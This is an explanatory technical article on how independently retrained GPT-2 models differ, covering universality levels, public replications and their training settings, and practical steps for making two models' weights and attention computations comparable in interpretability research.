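# How independently retrained GPT-2 models differ, and what this means for interpretability

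## GPT-2, retraining, and what it means for two models to be the same

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. People use the name "GPT-2" for both the architecture, which fixes how many parts the model has and how they connect, and the weights, the millions of numbers that OpenAI's training run produced. Since 2019, university groups and individuals have taken the same architecture, set its weights to new random numbers and trained it again. Such a *retrained model* uses none of OpenAI's weights, unlike a fine-tuned model, whose training starts from them.

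Retrained GPT-2 models often predict text about as well as one another, but their weights differ almost everywhere. This is a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a model arrives at its predictions. A researcher who finds a part with a clear function in one GPT-2 has learned about one set of weights, and the finding may not hold for GPT-2 in general. Checking whether it does requires some knowledge of the model's internals.

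### Inside GPT-2 small

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described four sizes of GPT-2, from 12 layers to 48. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

For each token in the text, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers that stands for the token and adds another vector of 768 numbers that stands for its position: first, second, third and so on. Training sets both kinds of vector. Their sum is the start of the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) writes the whole computation out as a short loop, and the core of it is one line:

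stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block (MLP) with 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. A step called layer normalization comes before the heads and again before the MLP. It subtracts the mean of the stream's vector and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the vector's overall size stable. After the last layer and one more normalization, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities.

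That last matrix is the same one that supplied the token vectors at the start; Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists this sharing as a default setting. The matrix holds about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model, which partly explains why sources give different sizes for GPT-2 small. The 2019 paper gives 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a GPT-2-style model with separate input and output matrices, which has 163 million. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, list 160 million for the standard architecture, probably because they count the shared matrix twice.

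*Attention heads* move information between positions in the text. For every token a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, each 64 numbers long. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights, projected back to 768 numbers:

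attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √64) V

Some attention heads follow a very simple rule. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows that layer 4, head 11 (counting from 0) in OpenAI's GPT-2 small attends mainly to the previous token. This head scores 0.004 on the paper's 0-to-1 measure of how much a head's attention varies with the content of the text.

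A *neuron* works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the normalized stream, adds a constant and applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, called its activation, and adds the product to the stream. This lets a neuron that is active on the names of Canadian towns, for example, raise the probability of words that tend to follow them.

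Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. In GPT-2 it mostly goes to the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small went there on average, and more than 97% for some heads. They treated it as null attention and left it out of their analysis. This attention has little effect because a head's output for the first token is small. In one GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output for that token was 19.4 times smaller than its average for other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), which examines Google's Gemma 7B, calls this an "approximate no-op", an operation that changes almost nothing. Because idle heads attend mostly to the first token, two of them from unrelated models have nearly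 identical attention patterns, whatever each does when active.

### What a random seed fixes

Training begins with random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, to lower the *loss*. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

The *random seed* is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines the initial weights, which under Hugging Face's defaults come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Radford and colleagues also shrank the initial weights of the residual layers by a factor that depends on depth. The seed often determines the order of the training text and the pattern of *dropout* too. Dropout sets a random share of the values inside the model to zero at each training step, 10% in GPT-2's default settings. Two runs with the same text, code and number of steps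 can still follow different paths from the first step if their seeds differ.

The retrained models end up with nearly the same loss partly because the loss depends only on a model's outputs, and many settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes no predictions. That swap doesn't change how the model computes its outputs, but two models may also use different methods that work equally well, or divide the same work among different parts. And since the loss is an average over many tokens, one model can be better at closing brackets and another at recalling names without the average showing the difference.

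Networks that begin from different weights often perform alike, but this does not show whether they compute in largely the same way or in radically different ways. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) start from this uncertainty in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. Equal performance is not guaranteed either. van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who released 45 new training runs of the Pythia language models, cite earlier work in which slight changes to the starting conditions, including the seed, gave significantly different results.

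When a paper reports a result on "three seeds of GPT-2 small", the seeds may have nothing to do with training. *Beyond Importance* (2026) uses nearly this phrase for a ranking of GPT-2's components, but explains that the seeds apply to the sampling and matching of examples in the analysis. Repeating such an analysis shows that the ranking does not depend on which examples the researchers drew, but gives no evidence about whether it would hold for a separately trained GPT-2.

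### Universality, at four levels

The *universality hypothesis* is the claim that separately trained models learn the same features and circuits. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that represents a property of the input, and a circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Gurnee and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Chris Olah and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 and called it speculative.

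Two models can work the same way in a stronger or weaker sense, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found a case where only the weaker sense holds. The study trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group, a type of task that includes adding hours on a clock face. Every network used a variant of one algorithm, but networks with the same architecture could build it from different sets of internal representations, or learn the same representations in a different order. The paper concludes that analysing a single network is not enough to understand how networks in general produce a behaviour. These were tiny models on an artificial task, so the result does not settle anything about GPT-2, but it shows that whether two models work the same way can depend on how closely one compares them.

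Gurnee and colleagues therefore separate four levels of agreement.

Two models agree *functionally* if they make the same predictions from the same inputs, regardless of how they compute them. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, the blogger suzyahyah (2025) retrained GPT-2 small on a public corpus and matched the accuracy of OpenAI's weights on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation. The same model did not match them on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, or in its predictions on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. So even functional agreement depends on the test. It can also fail outright. Thomas's model had a loss of 3.944 on a test set where OpenAI's GPT-2 small had 3.500, so OpenAI's model gave the correct token about 1.56 times as much probability (as a geometric mean).

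*Algorithmic* agreement means that two models reach the same output by the same steps. In GPT-2, the attention sink is a good example because its steps are known for OpenAI's weights. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it to the first position's vector, which the first layer's MLP amplifies until it lines up with a constant that the heads add to all their queries. 99.7% of the sink remained when they blanked out the first token's own vector, but 3% remained when they gave the first position the second position's vector. Other architectures have sinks despite lacking one or another of these ingredients, so a shared sink does not imply a shared mechanism. The experiments used only OpenAI's weights. A retrained GPT-2 has all the ingredients available, but someone would have to repeat the interventions to know whether it uses them.

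Two models are the same at the *representational* level if they encode the same information, regardless of where they encode it. For example, five retrained GPT-2 models could all encode a token's absolute position in the residual stream, each along a different direction. They would match at this level, even though a number-by-number comparison of their residual streams would show no similarity.

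*Implementation* agreement is the most demanding level, requiring individual components to match. In a GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found such a neuron with close counterparts in the other four models they compared, but most neurons have no such counterpart.

Gurnee and colleagues stress that sameness is a matter of degree, since two components can be formally identical or merely resemble each other. The degree can also vary between parts of a model. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream much more alike across retrained models than the attention heads that write into it. A claim that something is "universal in GPT-2" means little unless we know the level at which the models are the same.

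### Seed, data and training procedure

A comparison also has to specify what changed between the models. Two GPT-2 models with the same architecture can differ in their seed, data or training procedure. Differences in data include which documents were used, how many, and in what mixture. OpenAI used WebText, a collection of slightly over 8 million documents linked from Reddit, and never released it. Most retrained models use OpenWebText, a public reconstruction. Training procedure covers the remaining choices, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning rate, dropout, numerical precision and the number of steps. Document order is hard to classify because Gurnee and colleagues list it under data, but in practice the seed often sets it.

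The cleanest comparison changes only the seed. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021) made this possible by releasing five small and five medium GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues chose these models because they assumed that a new seed is the smallest change one can make. If so, the agreement they measured is a rough upper limit on what to expect after larger changes. OpenAI's GPT-2 differs from the Stanford models in seed, data and training procedure, so a mismatch between them could come from any of the three.

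### One set of weights

This matters in practice because most of the detailed findings about GPT-2 small rest on the weights that OpenAI released. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit in them that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests roles for the heads in each layer, using a second network that breaks a head's output down into simpler features. It identifies layer 4, head 11 as a previous-token head, as Vig and Belinkov had done five years earlier by looking at attention patterns. This agreement is reassuring about the two methods, but both were applied to the same weights, so it counts as only one observation of GPT-2.

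"Layer 4, head 11" specifies a position in the network. Every retrained GPT-2 small has a head there, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 11 in one model needn't correspond to head 11 in another. The same function might be performed by another head in that layer, a head in a neighbouring layer, or several heads at once. Bali and colleagues complain that researchers rarely test circuits on other instances of the same architecture. They warn that someone could find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease and take it for a fact about the disease, when another seed would have produced a different circuit.

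According to Gurnee and colleagues, the answer also affects which interpretability work is worth doing. If universality largely holds, careful manual analysis of one model would apply to many others, and researchers could eventually compile a periodic table of circuits to consult whenever a new model appears. If the low-level details differ in every model, it makes little sense to spend months analyzing them by hand, and researchers would do better to work on automated methods that they can rerun on each new model.

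## The available GPT-2 models and how their training differed

Anyone who wants to check a finding on a second GPT-2 can use one of several public models or train a new one for as little as $20. The choice matters because each model has its own combination of seed, data and training procedure. Most findings come from OpenAI's weights, which have the poorest documentation.

### OpenAI's weights

OpenAI released one set of weights for each of the four sizes, but no *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. It also never disclosed the seeds, the optimizer settings, the numerical precision or the number of steps. Radford and colleagues give no dropout rate in their paper, though many people assume 10% because that is Hugging Face's default.

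How much OpenAI trained GPT-2 can only be guessed. Radford and colleagues put WebText at 40 GB. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, a 2026 series of blog posts, Thomas converts this to about 10 billion tokens, at four bytes per token. Using figures from another person's report, he calculates that OpenAI went through the text about 42 times, or about 420 billion tokens in all. He calls these numbers shaky.

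As a result, nobody can rerun OpenAI's training with one setting changed to find out why its model differs from a copy.

### OpenWebText and the early copies

OpenAI at first withheld its largest GPT-2 model, along with the training data and the code used to collect that data. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenAI considered a release too risky. Two master's students at Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, decided to replicate the model anyway.

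In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same size as the largest GPT-2. They started from the code of Grover, a language model that other researchers had built to study machine-written fake news. They changed its training objective to GPT-2's and left most of its other settings alone. The cloud computing would have cost about $50,000. On most datasets, the model's *perplexity* (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was similar to that of OpenAI's model. The researchers tried several times to get further details from OpenAI, without success.

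OpenGPT-2 is of limited use for interpretability today because most detailed findings concern GPT-2 small. But the students also released their training text, OpenWebText, which people were downloading almost 500,000 times a month by 2023.

To build OpenWebText, Gokaslan and colleagues collected the links in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, much as OpenAI had done for WebText. They extracted the text of each page, kept only English text, and removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They also removed near-duplicates by comparing the five-word sequences in each pair of documents, and dropped anything shorter than 128 tokens. They couldn't check whether OpenAI had filtered its pages in the same way.

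WebText contains short pages of a kind that OpenWebText leaves out. Of the roughly 260,000 WebText documents that OpenAI published, the shortest had 40 tokens. The token counts for the two datasets use different tokenizers, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in minimum length. The longest published document had 1,024 tokens, whereas OpenWebText has no upper limit. However, GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so OpenAI may have cut the published documents to that length.

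Many newer copies use *FineWeb*, a cleaned and deduplicated public corpus of general web pages. FineWeb has no Reddit filter, so it probably differs more from WebText, OpenAI's training data, than OpenWebText does. Nobody can measure the difference without WebText itself.

Other groups besides Brown's students replicated GPT-2. Gwern's *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* quotes OpenAI as having spoken with more than five groups that had done so within months of its announcement. Some early copies were clearly weaker than the original. *Best Practices for Finetuning Large Transformer Language models* (bkkaggle, 2020) reports a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText for a 124-million-parameter model, compared with 17 for OpenAI's, a difference of 0.21 in loss. bkkaggle estimated that the model had trained for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI's. Such a copy is a poor choice for a comparison, because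 a circuit it lacks might have appeared with more training.

### The Stanford models

The Stanford models are the best first choice for most comparisons because the team changed only the seed within each size. Stanford CRFM trained five small and five medium models on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps each, using a codebase called Mistral (unrelated to the French AI company). Both sizes use the seeds 21, 49, 81, 343 and 777. The small models are named Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse, which is where the letters a to e come from.

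Each run has 610 checkpoints, saved every 10 steps for the first 100 steps and less often after that, with one every 1,000 steps from step 20,000. Researchers can use them to see when a neuron or circuit appears, and whether the timing is the same for every seed. The full set takes up 22 terabytes, so the team put only part of it online at first. Intermediate checkpoints for Stanford CRFM's *alias-gpt2-small-x21* were added to Hugging Face in February 2022, according to its commit history.

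The team trained these models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers knew well but which had little track record for training large models from scratch. To save time and memory, they used *mixed precision*, with 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for the rest. The largest finite value that the 16-bit format they used can represent is 65,504. Runs kept crashing, at different points each time, and the problem got worse with larger models.

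The team traced the problem to the attention heads using its logs of activation sizes in every layer. In some runs, the dot products of queries and keys (a head's raw attention scores) grew until they overflowed the 16-bit format. The same model trained without trouble in full 32-bit precision. Changing the learning rate, the Adam optimizer's settings or the amount of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) did not help.

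The team eventually found the answer in other groups' code. GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3-style models, used a library that switched to 32-bit numbers for this one dot product by default, a step called *upcasting*. Nvidia's Megatron-LM did the same and also divided the keys by the layer number, which keeps scores in deep layers small. The team adopted both fixes, but complained that neither was common knowledge and that papers rarely mention such choices.

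Stanford NLP's *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face* lists the two settings that turn on these fixes in Hugging Face's GPT-2 configuration, `reorder_and_upcast_attn` and `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx`. Upcasting affects only rounding, but dividing by the layer number changes what the model computes, so that setting has to stay on whenever someone runs these weights.

With both fixes the runs finished, but Stanford CRFM warned that many of them might have "structural flaws". Its evidence was that some runs had a noticeably lower *loss scale* than others. The loss scale is a large number that the software multiplies the loss by before computing gradients, because very small gradients would otherwise round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. If the gradients then overflow, the software skips that update and lowers the loss scale, so a lower loss scale suggests that a run overflowed more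 often. The team didn't know whether this affected what the models could do, or whether other groups' models had the same problem.

This complicates using the models to study the effects of seeds. Suppose four of the five small models have a certain attention head and the fifth doesn't. The fifth may have learned a different solution, as any new seed might, or its seed may have triggered numerical problems during training. The team published the training logs, including logs of the failed runs, so it makes sense to check the odd model's loss scale before reporting an effect of the seed.

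Stanford CRFM trained Alias from random weights, and its checkpoints go back to step 10. The documentation on Hugging Face is thin. The *Model Card for alias-gpt2-small-x21* has "More information needed" in many fields and lists OpenAI's GPT-2 as the "Parent Model", which could lead a reader to think that Alias is a fine-tuned copy.

### Training a copy to order

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has published two short programs for training GPT-2. *nanoGPT* consists of a training loop and a model definition of about 300 lines each. It is set up to reproduce GPT-2 on OpenWebText and can load OpenAI's weights, so the same code can run both the original and the copy. Its default settings are 600,000 steps, no dropout and *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers. Stanford's software did not support *bfloat16* in 2021.

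*llm.c* does the same job in C and CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) links to Karpathy's instructions for training GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb with eight A100 chips. This is probably a small fraction of the training OpenAI's model had, if Thomas's estimate is even roughly right.

These programs let a researcher control how two models differ. To find out whether a neuron depends on the data, a researcher can train one model on OpenWebText and another on FineWeb, with the same code and seed. No pair of the ready-made models above allows this comparison. The default settings need checking first, because nanoGPT's leave out the constants (biases) that GPT-2 adds in its layers. The attention sink that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced in OpenAI's weights depends on one of these biases, so a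 nanoGPT model with default settings can't produce its sink in that way.

Bali and colleagues also retrained their own models for their 2026 study of attention heads. Thomas's models are a newer public set in which he mostly changed one thing at a time. He trained the first in about 48 hours on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 3090 (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*). He trained most of the later ones for about three and a half hours on a rented cloud machine, using 3.3 billion tokens of FineWeb.

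Thomas's baseline had a test loss of 3.692. Removing dropout lowered the loss to 3.641, and scheduling the learning rate to change over the run lowered it to 3.602. Sharing the input and output matrix, as OpenAI's GPT-2 does, raised it to 3.874. Training in full 32-bit precision barely changed the loss, to 3.679, and took more than twice as long. Each figure comes from a single run.

To see how much of this was chance, Thomas first repeated the baseline with the same seed, on another machine and more than a month later, and got a bit-for-bit identical model. Two other seeds gave losses of 3.673 and 3.654. The losses for the three seeds span 0.038, about three times the apparent gain from 32-bit precision.

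Thomas then varied the initial weights and the later randomness (chiefly dropout) separately, though one seed usually controls both. Three runs with the same initial weights but different later randomness had losses of 3.692, 3.681 and 3.681. Three runs with different initial weights but the same later randomness had losses of 3.681, 3.674 and 3.664. He reported standard deviations of 0.0087 for the first group and 0.0121 for the second, compared with 0.0155 when both varied, and concluded that most of the variation came from the initial weights.

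However, he forgot to divide the sum of squares by the number of runs when calculating the first two standard deviations. The correct values are 0.0050 and 0.0070, and with three runs in each group, the difference between them means very little. The models are still valuable because neither OpenAI nor Stanford released any pair of models that start from the same weights and then diverge.

| Models | Text | Amount of training | Optimizer, dropout, precision | Seeds and checkpoints | What a comparison can isolate |
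|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2, four sizes | WebText (unreleased) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One undisclosed seed per size; final weights only | No single cause, because seed, data and procedure all differ from the other models here |
| OpenGPT-2, largest size only | OpenWebText | Not in the announcement | Mostly Grover's settings | One model | No single cause; shows whether a finding about the largest size survives retraining |
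| Stanford, five small and five medium | OpenWebText | 400,000 steps | Adam; dropout not in the announcement (library default 10%); mixed precision with 32-bit attention scores | Five seeds per size; 610 checkpoints per run | The seed, within one size; also when a component appears during training |
| nanoGPT | OpenWebText | 600,000 steps by default | AdamW, no dropout, bfloat16 by default | The user's choice | Any one setting that the user changes between two runs |
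| llm.c | FineWeb | 10 billion tokens in Karpathy's 2024 instructions | AdamW, no dropout, bfloat16 by default | The user's choice | Any one setting that the user changes between two runs |
| Thomas's models | FineWeb | 3.3 billion tokens in most runs | AdamW; 10% dropout and mixed precision in most runs | Several seeds; final weights | Initial weights, later randomness or one training choice, within his own set |

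### When the copy has the lower loss

A copy that matches OpenAI's loss may not be equivalent to the original. Some of Thomas's models beat OpenAI's GPT-2 small on test loss but did worse at following instructions.

Thomas fine-tuned each model on part of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with suitable responses, and stopped when its loss on held-out examples began to rise. Each model then answered a set of new questions. GPT 5.5 marked the answers out of 100, with all the models' answers to a question in front of it in shuffled order. These are some of the scores that Thomas published in part three of the series:

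| Model | Test loss | Fine-tuning passes until loss rose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 2 | 42.9 |
| Thomas, 6.4 billion tokens | 3.325 | 3 | 18.8 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens twice | 3.326 | 4 | 18.5 |
| Thomas, no dropout | 3.420 | 5 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 2 | 25.7 |
| Thomas, several improvements combined | 3.578 | 4 | 10.3 |
| Thomas, cloud baseline | 3.692 | 4 | 14.1 |
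| Thomas, educational pages only | 4.167 | 7 | 17.6 |

OpenAI's small model has fewer parameters than his models but outscored all of them, including five with a lower loss. Among his own models, loss and score were only weakly related. Combining the improvements lowered the loss but also the score, and the model trained on FineWeb's educational pages outscored several others despite having the highest loss of all.

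Part of the explanation is that the loss test favored Thomas's models. He took the test text from FineWeb, which his models had trained on and OpenAI's had not. A small lead on that text doesn't show that his models predict text better in general.

The score gap is harder to explain. Thomas first suspected the amount of training, because OpenAI's model had probably seen far more text than his. He trained one new model on 6.4 billion different tokens and another on two passes through the usual 3.2 billion. Before training them, he recorded a 70% chance that both would outscore all his existing models. The loss improved considerably, but the scores rose by only about a point over the most similar earlier model. In a second round of marking, one of the new models beat that earlier model by only 0.15 points. Thomas rightly called the result inconclusive, since even 6.4 billion tokens is only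 about 1.5% of his estimate for OpenAI's model.

Dropout was another possible explanation for the gap, since training with it might produce a model that adapts more easily to new tasks. Thomas's one comparable model trained with dropout scored lower than its counterpart without it, which is evidence against this idea. But that was a single run, and he also left dropout on while fine-tuning the model, so the score mixes two effects. He later noticed that his settings for OpenAI's weights turned dropout off during fine-tuning, and he examined fine-tuning dropout in part four. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because his models trained without dropout were also fine-tuned without it, and the best of them still scored more than five points below OpenAI's small model.

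The models trained on educational pages did better than their loss would suggest, so text quality may also affect how well a model learns to follow instructions. Thomas has not tested this directly, and he can't train a model on WebText, OpenAI's dataset, because he doesn't have it.

The exact scores may not be reliable. In part two, Thomas reported that his code had tested each model with weights from after the loss rose, instead of restoring the earlier ones as intended. ChatGPT spotted the mistake when he asked it to check a draft. After he fixed it and added held-out examples, one of his models moved up from eleventh place to third, though he suspects he had also used the wrong dropout setting for that model the first time. OpenAI's two models stayed first and second.

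The judge, GPT 5.5, is a further source of error because it is stricter in some rounds than in others, and Thomas ignores differences of a point or two. Marking the same answers again measures how much the judge varies, but not how much a score would change if he fine-tuned the same model again with a new seed. OpenAI's lead remained after the bug fix and repeated marking, so it is probably real for this test. The order of Thomas's own models and the cause of the gap are much less certain.

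Thomas's results show that models with similar losses can respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning. He did not examine the models' internals, so the results don't show which neurons or heads differ. It is worth checking a copy's loss before choosing it, since a high loss suggests unfinished training, but a low loss is no evidence that a finding from OpenAI's GPT-2 will hold in that copy.

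### Faster models that are not copies

Some of the best-known recent projects with "GPT-2" in the title do not reproduce it. *nanochat*, another of Karpathy's programs, instead aims to match GPT-2's abilities as cheaply as possible. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reports that nanochat beat GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests, after about three hours of training that cost $73. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* specifies that the comparison was with OpenAI's largest GPT-2, which Karpathy estimates cost $43,000 to train.

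Many of the gains came from modded-nanogpt, a public "speedrun" in which people compete to train a model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Contestants are allowed to change the architecture. Both projects drop GPT-2's learned position vectors and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. They also replace the GELU function in the neurons and normalize queries and keys before comparing them.

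These changes remove parts of the model that findings about GPT-2 refer to. For example, nanochat lacks the first-position vector from which OpenAI's attention sink starts, so a sink in nanochat would not show whether retrained GPT-2 models share OpenAI's mechanism. If a finding reappears in nanochat, that is evidence that it applies beyond GPT-2, because the architecture, data and seed all differ.

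Thomas's models and default nanoGPT models keep most of GPT-2's design but change a few parts, so whether they count as copies depends on the finding being tested. For example, GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, while most of Thomas's models have separate input and output matrices. This difference may matter little for a finding about a head that attends to the previous token, but models with separate matrices can't be used to test a claim about how GPT-2 uses its shared matrix.

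## Making two GPT-2 models comparable

Once a researcher has chosen two GPT-2 models, a difference between them can still be spurious because the software may run one of them incorrectly, or because the two may do the same thing with weights that look unrelated. This section starts with the first problem because it is easier to fix.

### Running both models the same way

The Stanford models need the most care because their attention heads divide each query-key product by the layer number as well as by the usual 8 (the square root of the head's width).

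Hugging Face's setting for this extra division, `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx`, is off by default. Hugging Face gives the factor as "1 / layer_idx + 1", which must mean 1 / (layer_idx + 1) because its library counts layers from 0. The model code in Hugging Face's *Update modeling_gpt2.py* divides by the square root and then by the layer number.

If a query-key product in layer 12 is 96, the first division gives 96/8 = 12 and the second gives 12/12 = 1. If the only other token has a score of 0, the head puts 73% of its attention on the first token. Without the second division, it would put 99.9994% there. When a Stanford model runs with the setting off, its late heads therefore put nearly all their attention on single tokens because of the missing division, not because of the model's seed. The first layer is unaffected because its second division is by 1. The error grows with depth, so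 a researcher could easily mistake it for a real property of late layers.

Even a correct configuration may not be enough. SemanticDiff's *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* reproduces the description of a fix to Hugging Face's library, which had silently ignored the setting whenever it computed attention with SDPA or FlashAttention, two fast routines. John6666 (2025), in *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, suggested on a user forum that SDPA had become the default. If that is right, anyone who loaded a Stanford model in an affected version without choosing a routine got the wrong attention scores. OpenAI's weights were unaffected because the fast routines already divide by the square root of the head's width, the only scaling those weights need.

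The safest option is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, the slower routine that did apply the setting. Comparing its outputs with the default routine's on the same text shows whether the installed version has the bug. The developers' test for SDPA allows differences of about 0.0001.

Many interpretability researchers instead use TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activations. Its `HookedTransformerConfig` has a setting of the same name, which is also off by default. One line of code prints the setting's value after a Stanford model is loaded.

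Anyone who plans to compare weights can divide the query weights and biases in layer *n* by *n* and then switch the setting off. This leaves every attention score unchanged and puts the Stanford weights in the same form as those of a standard GPT-2.

The two libraries also begin a text differently. GPT-2 has a special token, number 50256, that can mark the start of a text. TransformerLens adds this token by default, even for models trained without one, but Hugging Face's tokenizer doesn't. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* explains that the token is added because attention heads tend to attend to position 0 when they are otherwise inactive. Without the token, the first word of the text receives this attention (becoming the "attention sink"), and every later word has a different position vector. Both models need the same convention, and it is usually best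 to leave position 0 out of any average.

Smaller details of the input matter too. A space before "Hello" changes its token from 15496 to 18435. When texts in a batch differ in length, padding should go on the right, because padding on the left moves the text to later positions. Dropout should be off for both models.

### Folding in layer normalization

Layer normalization centres and rescales the residual stream's vector, then multiplies each of its 768 numbers by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β. The next step is always a matrix multiplication, so a large gain with a small weight can give the same result as a small gain with a large weight. For example, a gain of 2 followed by a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 1, but comparing the weights alone would show a twofold difference.

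Folding removes this ambiguity by moving the gain and offset into the next layer. If **x** is the stream's vector written as a row, and W and b are the next layer's weights and constants, then

LayerNorm(**x**) W + b = norm(**x**) W′ + b′, with W′ = diag(γ) W and b′ = b + βW

where norm(**x**) is the normalization without gain or offset. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, take this a step further. Since normalization subtracts the mean anyway, they also subtract it from everything that layers write to the stream. Normalization then only has to divide by the vector's size, a simpler operation called RMSNorm.

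TransformerLens can do both steps. The option for the first, `fold_ln`, is off by default according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*, so it is worth setting explicitly for both models. The centring function in TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* centres the token vectors, the position vectors and the output weights of the layers. Another function centres the matrix that produces the final scores, which shifts all 50,257 scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

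GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token vectors and its output. Folding puts the last normalization's gain into the output matrix only, so the two no longer match. Claims about the shared matrix must therefore be based on the unfolded weights.

### Different weights, same function

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how similarly the models behave, even in a very small network. For example, model A in the table is a layer with two inputs and two neurons whose output is 2·GELU(x₁) − GELU(x₂). Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its output is the same. Model C has A's incoming weights, but its outgoing weights are zero, so it always outputs zero.

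| Model | Neuron 1: incoming; outgoing | Neuron 2: incoming; outgoing | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0); 2 | (0, 1); −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1); −1 | (1, 0); 2 | 4.69 |
| C | (1, 0); 0 | (0, 1); 0 | 2.24 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. Model B computes exactly the same function as A, but model C, which does nothing, is closer to A. Averaging the weights of A and B does not preserve their shared function. A and B each output about 6 for the input (3, 0) and about −3 for (0, 3), while the averaged model outputs 1.4 for both.

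GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. The 12 heads in each layer can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, note that reordering is the only change a layer of GELU neurons allows without altering its function. Mixing two neurons would alter it, so single neurons are reasonable units to match.

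Heads are harder to match one to one. Theus and colleagues point out that one head can be split into two with the same queries and keys, as long as their value-output weights add up to the original's. For example, one could have 30% of those weights and the other 70%. A model with a spare head could therefore use two heads for what another model does with one, and one-to-one matching would miss part of that computation.

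There is further freedom inside each head. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, the replacement

W_Q → W_Q M,  W_K → W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ

leaves the scores unchanged, provided that the query and key biases change in the same way. Doubling every query and halving every key is the simplest example. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, with W_V → W_V M and W_O → M⁻¹ W_O. Some newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the first replacement, but GPT-2 does not. Two heads should therefore be compared by the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, since the separate matrices are partly arbitrary.

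Finally, the whole residual stream can be rotated. Let G be an orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. If every layer that writes to the stream multiplies its output by G, and every layer that reads from the stream first undoes G, the predictions stay the same. G must be the same throughout the model because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote. The gain must be folded in first because it scales each of the 768 numbers separately, and a rotation mixes them.

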